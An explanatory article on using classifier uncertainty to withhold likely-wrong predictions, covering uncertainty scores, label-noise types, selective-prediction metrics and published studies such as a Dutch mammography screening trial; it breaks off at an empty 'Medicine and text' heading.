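# Predictive uncertainty as a filter for wrong predictions, and how label noise weakens it

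## Withholding uncertain predictions, and what label noise is

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "diseased" for a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learned from labelled examples, and they can output a number with each answer that indicates how uncertain it is. Selective prediction uses this number as a filter. The system withholds answers with high uncertainty and usually passes those inputs to a person. This works only if wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The degree to which they do is called the separation. Label noise, meaning recorded labels that differ from the true ones, can weaken the separation. It can also make the measured separation inaccurate even when the actual separation is unchanged.

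In the Dutch breast-cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested how much of that reading software could take over. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the results for 41,469 past exams. For each exam, the software outputs a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score for that probability. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise, the woman is recalled for more tests only if the probability of malignancy is above a second threshold. The team chose both thresholds on half of the women and tested the scheme on the other half. The software handled 38% of the exams without a radiologist. The scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for double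 reading, and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

Most of that saving came from the uncertainty score. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a trade-press account of the same study, ignoring uncertainty and sending radiologists the exams with the highest malignancy scores would have left them 91.1% of the exams to read for similar results. The software was also better at distinguishing exams with cancer from those without when uncertainty was below the threshold. Given one exam of each kind, it scored the one with cancer higher 96% of the time among these exams, compared with 87% among the uncertain ones.

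The filter let through one cancer that screening had caught. A 52-year-old woman's exam had a malignancy score too low for recall and an uncertainty score of 0.57, which counted as certain. The first radiologist had also seen nothing, but the second flagged it. A threshold on uncertainty can't stop wrong answers with low uncertainty without also withholding many correct ones. The study was retrospective and used data from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the 38% may not carry over to other clinics. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had proposed the same division of labour three years earlier in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*.

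### From raw scores to an uncertainty score

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one raw score per class. These can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function known as the softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw score for class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and cars outputs the scores 3, 1 and 0 for some picture. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for car, so the network predicts "cat".

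The confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 0.84 in this case. One minus the confidence is the simplest uncertainty score, and it costs nothing extra to compute. Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + … + p(K) log₂ p(K)]

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the cat picture it is 0.76 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58.

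Confidence and entropy always rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are three or more. Suppose one picture has probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another has 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A filter on confidence withholds the first picture first, because its confidence is lower. A filter on entropy withholds the second first, because its entropy is higher (1.37 bits against 0.99). If the probabilities are accurate, filtering on confidence works better here, because the first prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong and the second has a 40% chance.

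Both scores come from a single network, which can give a high probability to a wrong answer. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If one member gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", and another gives the reverse, each has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Because they disagree, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit.

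Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, and is normally turned off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same input through the network many times, and averages the slightly different outputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis on selective prediction, describes both methods and in each uses the highest probability in the averaged output as the score. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* applies Monte Carlo dropout to seven kinds of skin lesion, with uncertain cases going to a physician. The extra computing does not always help. Verboom's team compared eight scores, and those taken straight from the output probability did at least as well as those from Monte Carlo dropout.

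A high uncertainty score can have two different causes. Data uncertainty (also called "aleatoric") is present when the input does not determine the label. A photograph may be so blurred that the animal in it could be a cat or a small dog, and more photographs like it would not help. Model uncertainty ("epistemic") comes from limited knowledge. The network has seen few pictures of this breed, and seeing more would resolve the uncertainty. Data uncertainty is usually described as irreducible because more samples from the same process do not reduce it, but Gala points out in the lecture slides *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* that a sharper camera or a more careful annotator changes the process and can reduce it. The entropy of an averaged prediction combines both kinds of uncertainty.

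### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier, an uncertainty score and a threshold. It returns the classifier's answer if the score is at or below the threshold and returns nothing otherwise. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and a threshold withholds the 200 most uncertain predictions. If 70 of the errors are among them, coverage is 80% and the selective risk is 30 in 800, or 3.75%, down from 10%. If the uncertainty score were unrelated to errors, only about 20 errors would be withheld. The selective risk would then be about 80 in 800, still 10%, so sending the 200 withheld cases to a person would not make the remaining predictions more accurate. The benefit of withholding therefore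 depends on how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones, which researchers often measure with the AUROC.

Lowering the threshold normally trades coverage for risk, and something outside the classifier has to fix the exchange rate. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two usual goals: the lowest risk at an acceptable coverage, or the highest coverage at an acceptable risk. An older answer, Chow's rule, goes back to work from 1957 and puts a price on withholding. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and a withheld answer cost c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, since that is the chance of being wrong. Withholding costs c whatever happens. The rule is therefore to withhold when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of withholding, that is, when p falls below 1 − c. (At exactly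 1 − c the two cost the same; Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, resolve the tie in favour of withholding.)

With c = 0.2 the cut-off is 0.8, so the system answers for the cat picture, which is at 0.84. If an error is fifty times as bad as asking a specialist to take a second look, c is 0.02 and the system should withhold predictions below 0.98.

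Chow's rule is optimal when p is the true probability, but a network only estimates it, and modern networks tend to be overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on which class is most probable and whether its probability exceeds the cut-off. At c = 0.2 the cut-off is 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if the network estimates 0.85 when the true probability is 0.7, the system answers when it should not.

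A clinic may not know how to weigh a withheld answer against a wrong one, but it may know how many cases its staff can read. For that situation, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, for a given classifier and target coverage, the best policy answers inputs in order of expected error, lowest first, until it reaches the target. This policy depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if a network overstates every confidence by a similar amount, although Chow's rule then fails. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers, is a different property from separation, and wrong labels can damage either.

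### What label noise is

A dataset has label noise when some of its recorded labels differ from the true ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) lists several causes in medical imaging: cheap non-expert annotators, ambiguous images on which physicians disagree, and software that sometimes misreads written radiology reports when extracting diagnoses from them.

The definition assumes that a true label exists, which is a strong assumption. Gala cites an audit of Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions. A dermatologist checked 504 images and judged 3.4% to be wrongly labelled and 69.0% to be clearly diagnostic of the recorded condition. Most of the rest resembled the condition or would have needed further tests. Whether to count these as label noise or as data uncertainty is partly a matter of convention, and the choice greatly changes the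 noise rate.

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform, or symmetric, noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class. For example, annotators confuse cats with dogs more often than with cars. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance depends on the individual input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the standard example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

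A transition matrix describes the first two kinds completely. Each row stands for a true class, each column for a recorded class, and each entry is the probability that an example of the row's class ends up with the column's label. Here is an invented one with class-dependent noise:

| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
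| Car | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. If the three classes are equally common, 10.7% of all labels are wrong, but the errors are spread very unevenly. Every picture labeled "cat" shows at least an animal, and 17% of the pictures labeled "dog" are really cats. Uniform noise at a rate of 20% would put 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.10 everywhere else. The layout varies between papers. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) puts the true classes in the columns, so a reader who compares matrices from two papers should first check whether the true classes are in the rows or the columns.

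No single matrix can represent instance-dependent noise, because each input would need its own. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) observes that the two simpler models treat all members of a class alike and ignore the properties of individual examples. This omission is serious for an uncertainty filter, because instance-dependent errors can concentrate on the inputs the filter is meant to detect, such as blurry X-rays, on which a good classifier would be uncertain anyway. Uniform noise spreads wrong labels over easy and hard inputs alike, and Gala describes it as generally the least harmful kind and also the least realistic. De Juan and colleagues note, however, that methods built on class-dependent noise have worked in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs.

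*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows the common usage, calling uniform noise NCAR (noisy completely at random), class-dependent noise NAR (noisy at random) and instance-dependent noise NNAR (noisy not at random). The plain names are safer because this usage is not universal. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses NAR for random errors that depend on the input and keeps NNAR for errors that an adversary chooses.

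Someone may also corrupt labels on purpose. Diochnos distinguishes this deliberate poisoning from noise in two ways. A poisoning attacker picks which examples to alter and works within a budget set in advance, whereas chance determines where noise can occur, and noise has no budget. (Some noise models do let an adversary choose the wrong label where chance has allowed corruption.) A few well-placed errors can do harm that the same number of random errors would not, so a system's tolerance of 10% random noise is little guide to how it would fare against an attacker who controls 10% of the labels.

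### Where wrong labels enter

The kind of noise describes the pattern of the errors. It doesn't specify which labels are wrong, and a classifier with an uncertainty filter uses labels in up to three places.

Label noise is most often studied in the training set. Wrong labels there change the network's answers and probabilities, and hence its uncertainty scores. The harm persists after deployment, even if every label used from then on is correct.

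Labels are also used to test the system and set its threshold. Errors in these labels change what people conclude about the network, though the network and its scores stay the same. A correct prediction counts as an error if the recorded label is wrong, and if that prediction was confident, it looks like the filter's worst kind of failure. Gala points out that mislabelled test examples unfairly penalise uncertainty metrics. A threshold chosen on such data can also end up in the wrong place, which affects patients. The Dutch mammography study relied on labels in this way for both halves of its data. Its record of cancers came from screening and two years of follow-up, so an exam would count as normal if the tumour took longer to surface. Penso found that calibration, which uses a held-out set of labelled examples, was more susceptible to label noise than training the network.

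The third place is the input itself, since some classifiers receive labels as part of it. In *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues (2025) built a network that infers how far an intruder has advanced through a computer system. It takes in observations of the system together with the output of a "labelling function", which reduces low-level events to simple facts, such as whether the intruder has acquired credentials. Gaudenzi and colleagues call these facts labels, and they included them partly to simulate errors in them. These labels are separate from the class the network predicts, which is the stage of the attack. If the labelling function makes an error, the network will base its prediction on false information, even if the training and test data are both flawless. In Diochnos's terms, this is closer to attribute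 noise, the corruption of an input's features, than to label noise proper. Cleaning the training labels would not fix it, because the error occurs afresh with each new input.

All three are called "label noise", or something close to it, often without a qualifier. De Juan and colleagues use the phrase for noise in the data a classifier learns from. In Penso's work on calibration it chiefly means noise in the held-out validation set, and in the intrusion classifier it means noise in an input. A result about one need not hold for another, so two papers that appear to contradict each other on whether uncertainty remains useful under label noise may differ only in which labels were corrupted.

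In practice the first two places are hard to separate. Developers usually draw the training, validation and test sets from a single pool, so the habits of one group of annotators, or the quirks of one report-reading program, affect all three. Penso's experiments avoid part of the problem by calibrating on noisy labels and testing on clean ones. A hospital whose only labels come from its own archive has no clean test set.

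## How the separation is measured

When the test labels are correct, measuring the separation requires only a list of predictions, each with an uncertainty score and marked right or wrong. For example, classifier A makes ten predictions. Eight are correct, with uncertainties of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60. Two are wrong, with uncertainties of 0.40 and 0.70.

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction in which the wrong one is more uncertain, with ties counted as half. Here, two wrong and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. The error at 0.70 is more uncertain than all eight correct predictions, and the error at 0.40 is more uncertain than all but the one at 0.60. That makes 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. A filter that keeps the seven least uncertain predictions, those from 0.05 to 0.35, raises accuracy from 80% to 100% because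 all seven are correct.

Classifier B has the same eight correct scores, but its errors are at 0.12 and 0.40. The error at 0.12 is more uncertain than only three correct predictions, so the count falls to 3 + 7 = 10 and the AUROC to 10/16, or 0.63. The seven least uncertain predictions now include an error, so accuracy at the same coverage is 6/7, or 86%. Withholding three predictions still helps, but much less than for A. Both classifiers are right 80% of the time and differ only in how their errors rank by uncertainty.

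AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of errors a filter catches against the share of correct predictions it withholds, as the uncertainty threshold changes. The area under it equals the share of pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction in which the wrong one has the higher uncertainty, with ties counted as half.

### Curves and the areas under them

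Keeping seven predictions was an arbitrary choice. The accuracy–coverage curve shows the accuracy for every possible choice. Predictions are accepted one at a time, from least to most uncertain, and the curve plots the accuracy of those accepted so far against the share accepted. A's curve stays at 100% up to 70% coverage. It drops to 7/8 when the error at 0.40 is accepted, rises to 8/9, and ends at 80%, the overall accuracy. B's curve drops to 75% at the fourth prediction, then climbs slowly as more correct predictions are accepted. The risk–coverage curve is the same curve upside down, with selective risk in place of accuracy.

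The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* computes it as the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. For A, the risk is zero at the first seven coverages, then 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10, so the AURC is 0.044. For B, it is 0.131. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the predictions would be in random order with respect to error, so the expected risk would be 20% at every coverage and the expected AURC would be 0.200. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random order as its baseline.

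Even a perfect order can't bring the AURC to zero, because both errors have to come in by the time coverage reaches 100%. With the errors in the last two places, it is 0.031. The excess AURC subtracts this minimum, leaving 0.013 for A and 0.100 for B. (The prediction-rejection ratio, common in work on language models, also compares a score with random and ideal orders.)

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different average. Their "generalized risk" divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, so when A answers eight inputs its one error counts as 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 8. The area under this new curve is the AUGRC, and it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

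AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For A this is 0.0625 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.03, and for B it is 0.08. The number has a concrete meaning. Pick a prediction at random, set the threshold at its uncertainty, and pick another at random. The AUGRC is the chance that the second prediction is wrong and gets through. (The paper's own account in terms of two random draws leaves out a factor of one half, but its formula is right.)

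| Measure | A | B | Random order | Ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy at 70% coverage | 100% | 86% | 80% | 100% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.031 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.169 | 0 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A scores better than B on all five measures, but the measures don't always give the same ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not on the number of errors. A classifier that gets five of ten answers wrong, and gives those five the highest uncertainties, has a perfect AUROC of 1. Yet two of its seven least uncertain answers are wrong, whereas A's seven are all correct.

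AUROC and the error rate at a given coverage can also disagree when two classifiers are equally accurate. Suppose a classifier C also makes two errors in ten, fifth and seventh in the order. Its AUROC is 9/16, slightly worse than B's 10/16. At 40% coverage, however, C makes no errors and B makes one in four. At 70% coverage B is ahead, with one error in seven against C's two. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve throughout. Such a conflict can therefore arise only if the curves cross, and then the better model depends on the intended coverage.

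The AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, but it weights confident errors very heavily. Among ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from first place to second lowers the AURC by 0.1, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Either move lowers the AUGRC by 0.01. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, and the other came from a network trained with an explicit option to abstain. The abstaining network had both higher accuracy and a better ranking, yet the dropout entropy had the better AURC. This happened because a handful of the abstaining network's 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. The photographs behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so wrong test labels can distort the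 AURC in particular.

Whether that weighting is a flaw depends on the use. The AURC estimates the selective risk of a system whose target coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and at low coverage one confident error makes up a large share of the answers. The AUGRC estimates the share of all inputs, including withheld ones, that lead to an undetected error. Traub and colleagues consider selective risk the right measure once the threshold is fixed, and object only to averaging it over all thresholds. When they ranked 13 uncertainty scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

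The excess AURC is the hardest to interpret because it still depends on accuracy after the ideal order's area is subtracted. On a large test set, randomly ordered scores have an excess of a × ln(1/a), where a is the accuracy. That is 0.31 for a classifier that is right 60% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time, although the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. A lower excess can therefore reflect higher accuracy, even when the scores are no better at separating wrong predictions from right ones.

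*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) tested nine kinds of uncertainty score on a multilingual classifier that sorts sentences into simple and complex, using nine measures of separation, calibration and selective prediction. The scores did not perform consistently across the measures, but plain confidence did well on nearly all of them, which surprised Khallaf and Sharoff given its reputation for poor calibration. Withholding the 10% most uncertain sentences raised macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, from 0.81 to 0.85.

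### The distance from a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, take the ideal order as their benchmark and ask why real systems fall short of it. If a classifier's overall accuracy is a, an ideal order accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Its accuracy at coverage c is then

- 1, when c is at most a
- a / c, when c is greater than a.

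The gap at coverage c is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. At 70% coverage, the gap is zero for A and 1/7 for B. The excess AURC is the gap averaged over all coverages.

This benchmark is an upper limit that often no score can reach. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right on every input, and nothing in the inputs shows which answers will be wrong. Any selection of its answers will then be about 80% accurate, while the benchmark accuracy is 100% up to 80% coverage. A better uncertainty score would not reduce this 20-point gap.

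Rabanser and Papernot therefore bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise: the average chance, among accepted inputs, that even the best possible classifier would be wrong.
- Approximation error: how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
- Ranking error: how much accuracy is lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It is the average chance of a correct answer among the inputs where that chance is highest, minus the average among the inputs the filter really accepts.
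- Statistical error: the effect of a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of its size.
- Everything else, mainly imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data met in use.

The list is sensible, but the published definition of approximation error is wrong. For two classes, 0 and 1, Rabanser and Papernot define it as the average of |η_h − η| over the accepted inputs, where η is the probability that an input's label is 1 and η_h is the probability that the classifier's prediction for that input is right. Whenever the classifier predicts 1, η_h equals η, so the difference is zero however bad the prediction is. When the classifier predicts 0 and is certain to be right, η is 0 and η_h is 1, so a perfect prediction gets the largest possible error.

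The bound can fail with this definition. If η is 0.2 for every input and the classifier always predicts 1, it is right 20% of the time. At 20% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 20%, a gap of 0.8. The Bayes noise is 0.2, since the best classifier would always predict 0 and be wrong 20% of the time. The approximation error is zero by the published formula, and the ranking error is zero because all inputs are alike. These terms add up to only 0.2, and with a large enough test set the statistical term is too small to make up the shortfall. The appendix proof does not fix the formula, because it gets the approximation and Bayes terms from the difference between η_h and an indicator of whether the prediction was right, and that difference averages to zero.

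The bound holds if approximation error is defined as the average of max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, the best possible chance of being right minus the actual chance. In the example this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and adding the Bayes noise of 0.2 gives 0.8, which matches the gap. This bound is loose, however, because Bayes noise and approximation error together now equal the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. Adding the ranking error therefore counts some of the shortfall twice. Averaging the first two terms over the inputs that an ideal ranking would accept removes the double counting, and the three terms then sum exactly to the selective risk. In either form, the terms are more useful for identifying possible causes of the shortfall than for measuring how much each one contributes.

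The experiments measure the gap directly, so they don't rely on the faulty formula. One set uses "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. As Rabanser and Papernot added more noise to the points, the crescents overlapped more and the accuracy–coverage curve fell. Separately, they replaced logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, with a small neural network that can follow the crescents, and the gap shrank. Larger networks also had smaller gaps on photographs.

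To study label noise in real data, they used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of two photograph collections that people have relabelled, with mistakes and disagreements left in. They tested trained models on the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels, and found lower curves where the labels were noisier. The two experiments are weaker evidence about label noise than they seem, because neither corrupts the training labels of a fixed set of inputs and measures how the ranking changes. Moving the points in two moons creates data uncertainty without changing any recorded label. In the CIFAR experiment, the images people disagree about are also likely to be hard to recognise, so the models may have done worse on them even with perfect labels.

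The same difficulty affects the small test on language models. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Its accuracy was presumably much lower on the noisy questions, which can raise excess AURC even if the AUROC stays the same.

### Separation is not calibration

Divide all ten of A's uncertainties by ten. The errors used to average 0.55 and the correct predictions 0.23; now they average 0.055 and 0.023. The two groups are much closer together, but every prediction keeps its place in the order. The AUROC is still 15/16, and a threshold moved from 0.38 to 0.038 withholds the same three predictions. The same is true of squaring the scores, or of any other rescaling that preserves their order. If a plot shows the uncertainty distributions of right and wrong predictions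 moving together, that alone doesn't show that the filter has become worse. (A threshold left at 0.38 would now withhold nothing, which is a real problem in practice, but resetting it solves that.)

Rescaling confidence scores can completely change their calibration, and even perfectly calibrated scores may not separate correct predictions from wrong ones at all. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't be used to filter out wrong predictions.

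The rescaling must keep distinct scores distinct. Histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, creates ties, which the filter must then break at random. The same rescaling must also apply to every score. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained a model on each of five splits of the data and calibrated each model separately. Pooling the predictions mixed scores from five scales, so the AURC of the pool could differ appreciably from the average of the five models' AURCs.

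Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, can change the order in which inputs are ranked by confidence, but only when there are three or more classes. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident but never changes the predicted class. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which the order changes. One input has raw scores −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so a filter withholds the second input before the first. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so it withholds the first before the second. The first input has two classes that score moderately close to its top class, while the second has one that scores very close. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of the moderately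 close classes more, relative to the top class.

Such a swap lasts after the temperature has passed the point where the two confidences are equal. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the order is reversed at every temperature above about 1.7. They argue that swaps must be rare because the confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures, but this does not show that swaps are rare. Their frequency has to be measured, and *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) gives some evidence from 523 networks that classify photographs. Temperature scaling changed the AUROC, and the networks whose AUROC improved were not necessarily those whose calibration improved.

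Rabanser and Papernot's own experiments suggest that the effect on the ranking is small. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot obtained these results with a small convolutional network:

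| Uncertainty score | ECE | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Temperature-scaled confidence | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap, and for ResNet-18s, which are deeper networks, ensembling reduced it from 0.033 to 0.026. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to better ranking, since averaging several networks can reorder the predictions. Some of the reduction may come from higher accuracy, because ensembles usually make fewer errors and this also lowers the excess AURC. The AUROC of each ensemble would help distinguish these explanations.

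## Evidence that errors are more uncertain when labels are clean

A network's softmax probabilities are a poor guide to how often it is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether these probabilities could still rank a network's predictions from most to least likely to be correct. They trained ordinary networks on nine tasks with standard labels, separated the correct test predictions from the wrong ones, and compared the networks' confidence in each group.

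| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 53% |
| News stories, 6 subjects | 2.5% | 0.89 | 77% |
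| News stories, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 0.91 | 62% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 69% |

Every AUROC is far above 0.5, although the last column shows that a classifier can be confident when it is wrong. The digit classifier's mistakes had an average confidence of 86%, and a digit classifier given random noise was 91% confident. Ranking predictions by confidence still works because correct answers tended to have even higher confidence.

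When errors are rare, a filter with a high AUROC can still flag more correct predictions than wrong ones. For the digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that 48% of flagged predictions were errors, averaged over thresholds that catch anywhere from none to all of the errors. Flagging at random would have given 1.7%, so the uncertainty score is very informative, but a person checking the flagged digits would still find many correct ones.

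### Accuracy in exchange for coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used this ranking to guarantee an error rate. The user names a target, such as 2%. The method then tries a series of thresholds on labelled examples that the network did not train on. At each threshold it counts the errors among the accepted answers and computes, from the binomial distribution, an upper bound on the true error rate. A binary search looks for the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound under the target. In the experiments, the chance of the bound failing was at most one in a thousand. (All of this assumes that the labels used for counting errors are right.)

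On CIFAR-10, the network had an error rate of 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 79% of a new set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The 21% it left unclassified therefore contained almost nine-tenths of the errors.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder. A ResNet-50, a standard deep network for images, could classify 65% of the images with a target error rate of 10%, 49% with a target of 5%, and 26% with a target of 2%.

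On ImageNet, plain confidence filtered out errors better than Monte Carlo dropout did. At 60% coverage, filtering on confidence left an error rate of 10%, while filtering on how much the top class's probability varied between dropout passes left more than 20%.

### Hundreds of networks, and the rivals of plain confidence

Those results came from a few networks. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence separates correct from wrong predictions in 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They found AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 on ImageNet, with a median of 0.85, and 0.92 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

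The spread in AUROC on ImageNet makes a large practical difference. One vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was 99% accurate on its most confident 47% of images and 95% accurate on its most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC of all, never reached 95%, however few of its most confident images were kept. ViT-B/32-SAM, a small transformer, was less accurate overall but stayed above 95% whenever fewer than half of the images were kept.

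You can't judge from a network's accuracy how well its uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones. In one family of networks the AUROC rose as the networks became larger and more accurate, and in another it fell. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, improved the AUROC almost every time. Some vision transformers did far better than others, and Galil and colleagues could not explain why.

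Although plain confidence is uneven, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that none of the purpose-built scores they tested beat the softmax baselines (plain confidence, or confidence averaged over dropout passes) across a realistic range of conditions. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, they compared the scores on six image datasets, with both clean test images and images that differed from the training data. The purpose-built scores included ConfidNet, which trains an add-on to estimate the probability of the true class; networks with an option to abstain; and measures of how far an input lies from the training data.

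Other methods did sometimes beat plain confidence. With small convolutional networks, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.96 on images of lymph-node tissue, compared with 0.89 for plain confidence. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, ConfidNet had 0.71 and plain confidence again had 0.89. Averaging over dropout passes raised the AUROC slightly on all six datasets with these networks. This seems to conflict with the poor results for dropout on ImageNet, but the scores differ. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the variance between passes, and Galil and colleagues used the entropy.

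*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports similar results. On a ten-class photograph task, confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, and a score based on distance from the training data had 0.822. Combining the distance score with confidence and entropy gave 0.881, which is lower than the result without the distance score.

Shin and Kim's explanation in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) is that most such distances measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which the network's last layer has already extracted. They removed the main directions of variation from the network's internal features and measured distance only in what remained. Adding this distance to plain confidence matched or improved the ranking in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The gains were smaller where confidence already worked well. Between two versions of one network, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version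 whose confidence ranked its answers less well, and by 0.08 for the other.

### Medicine and text

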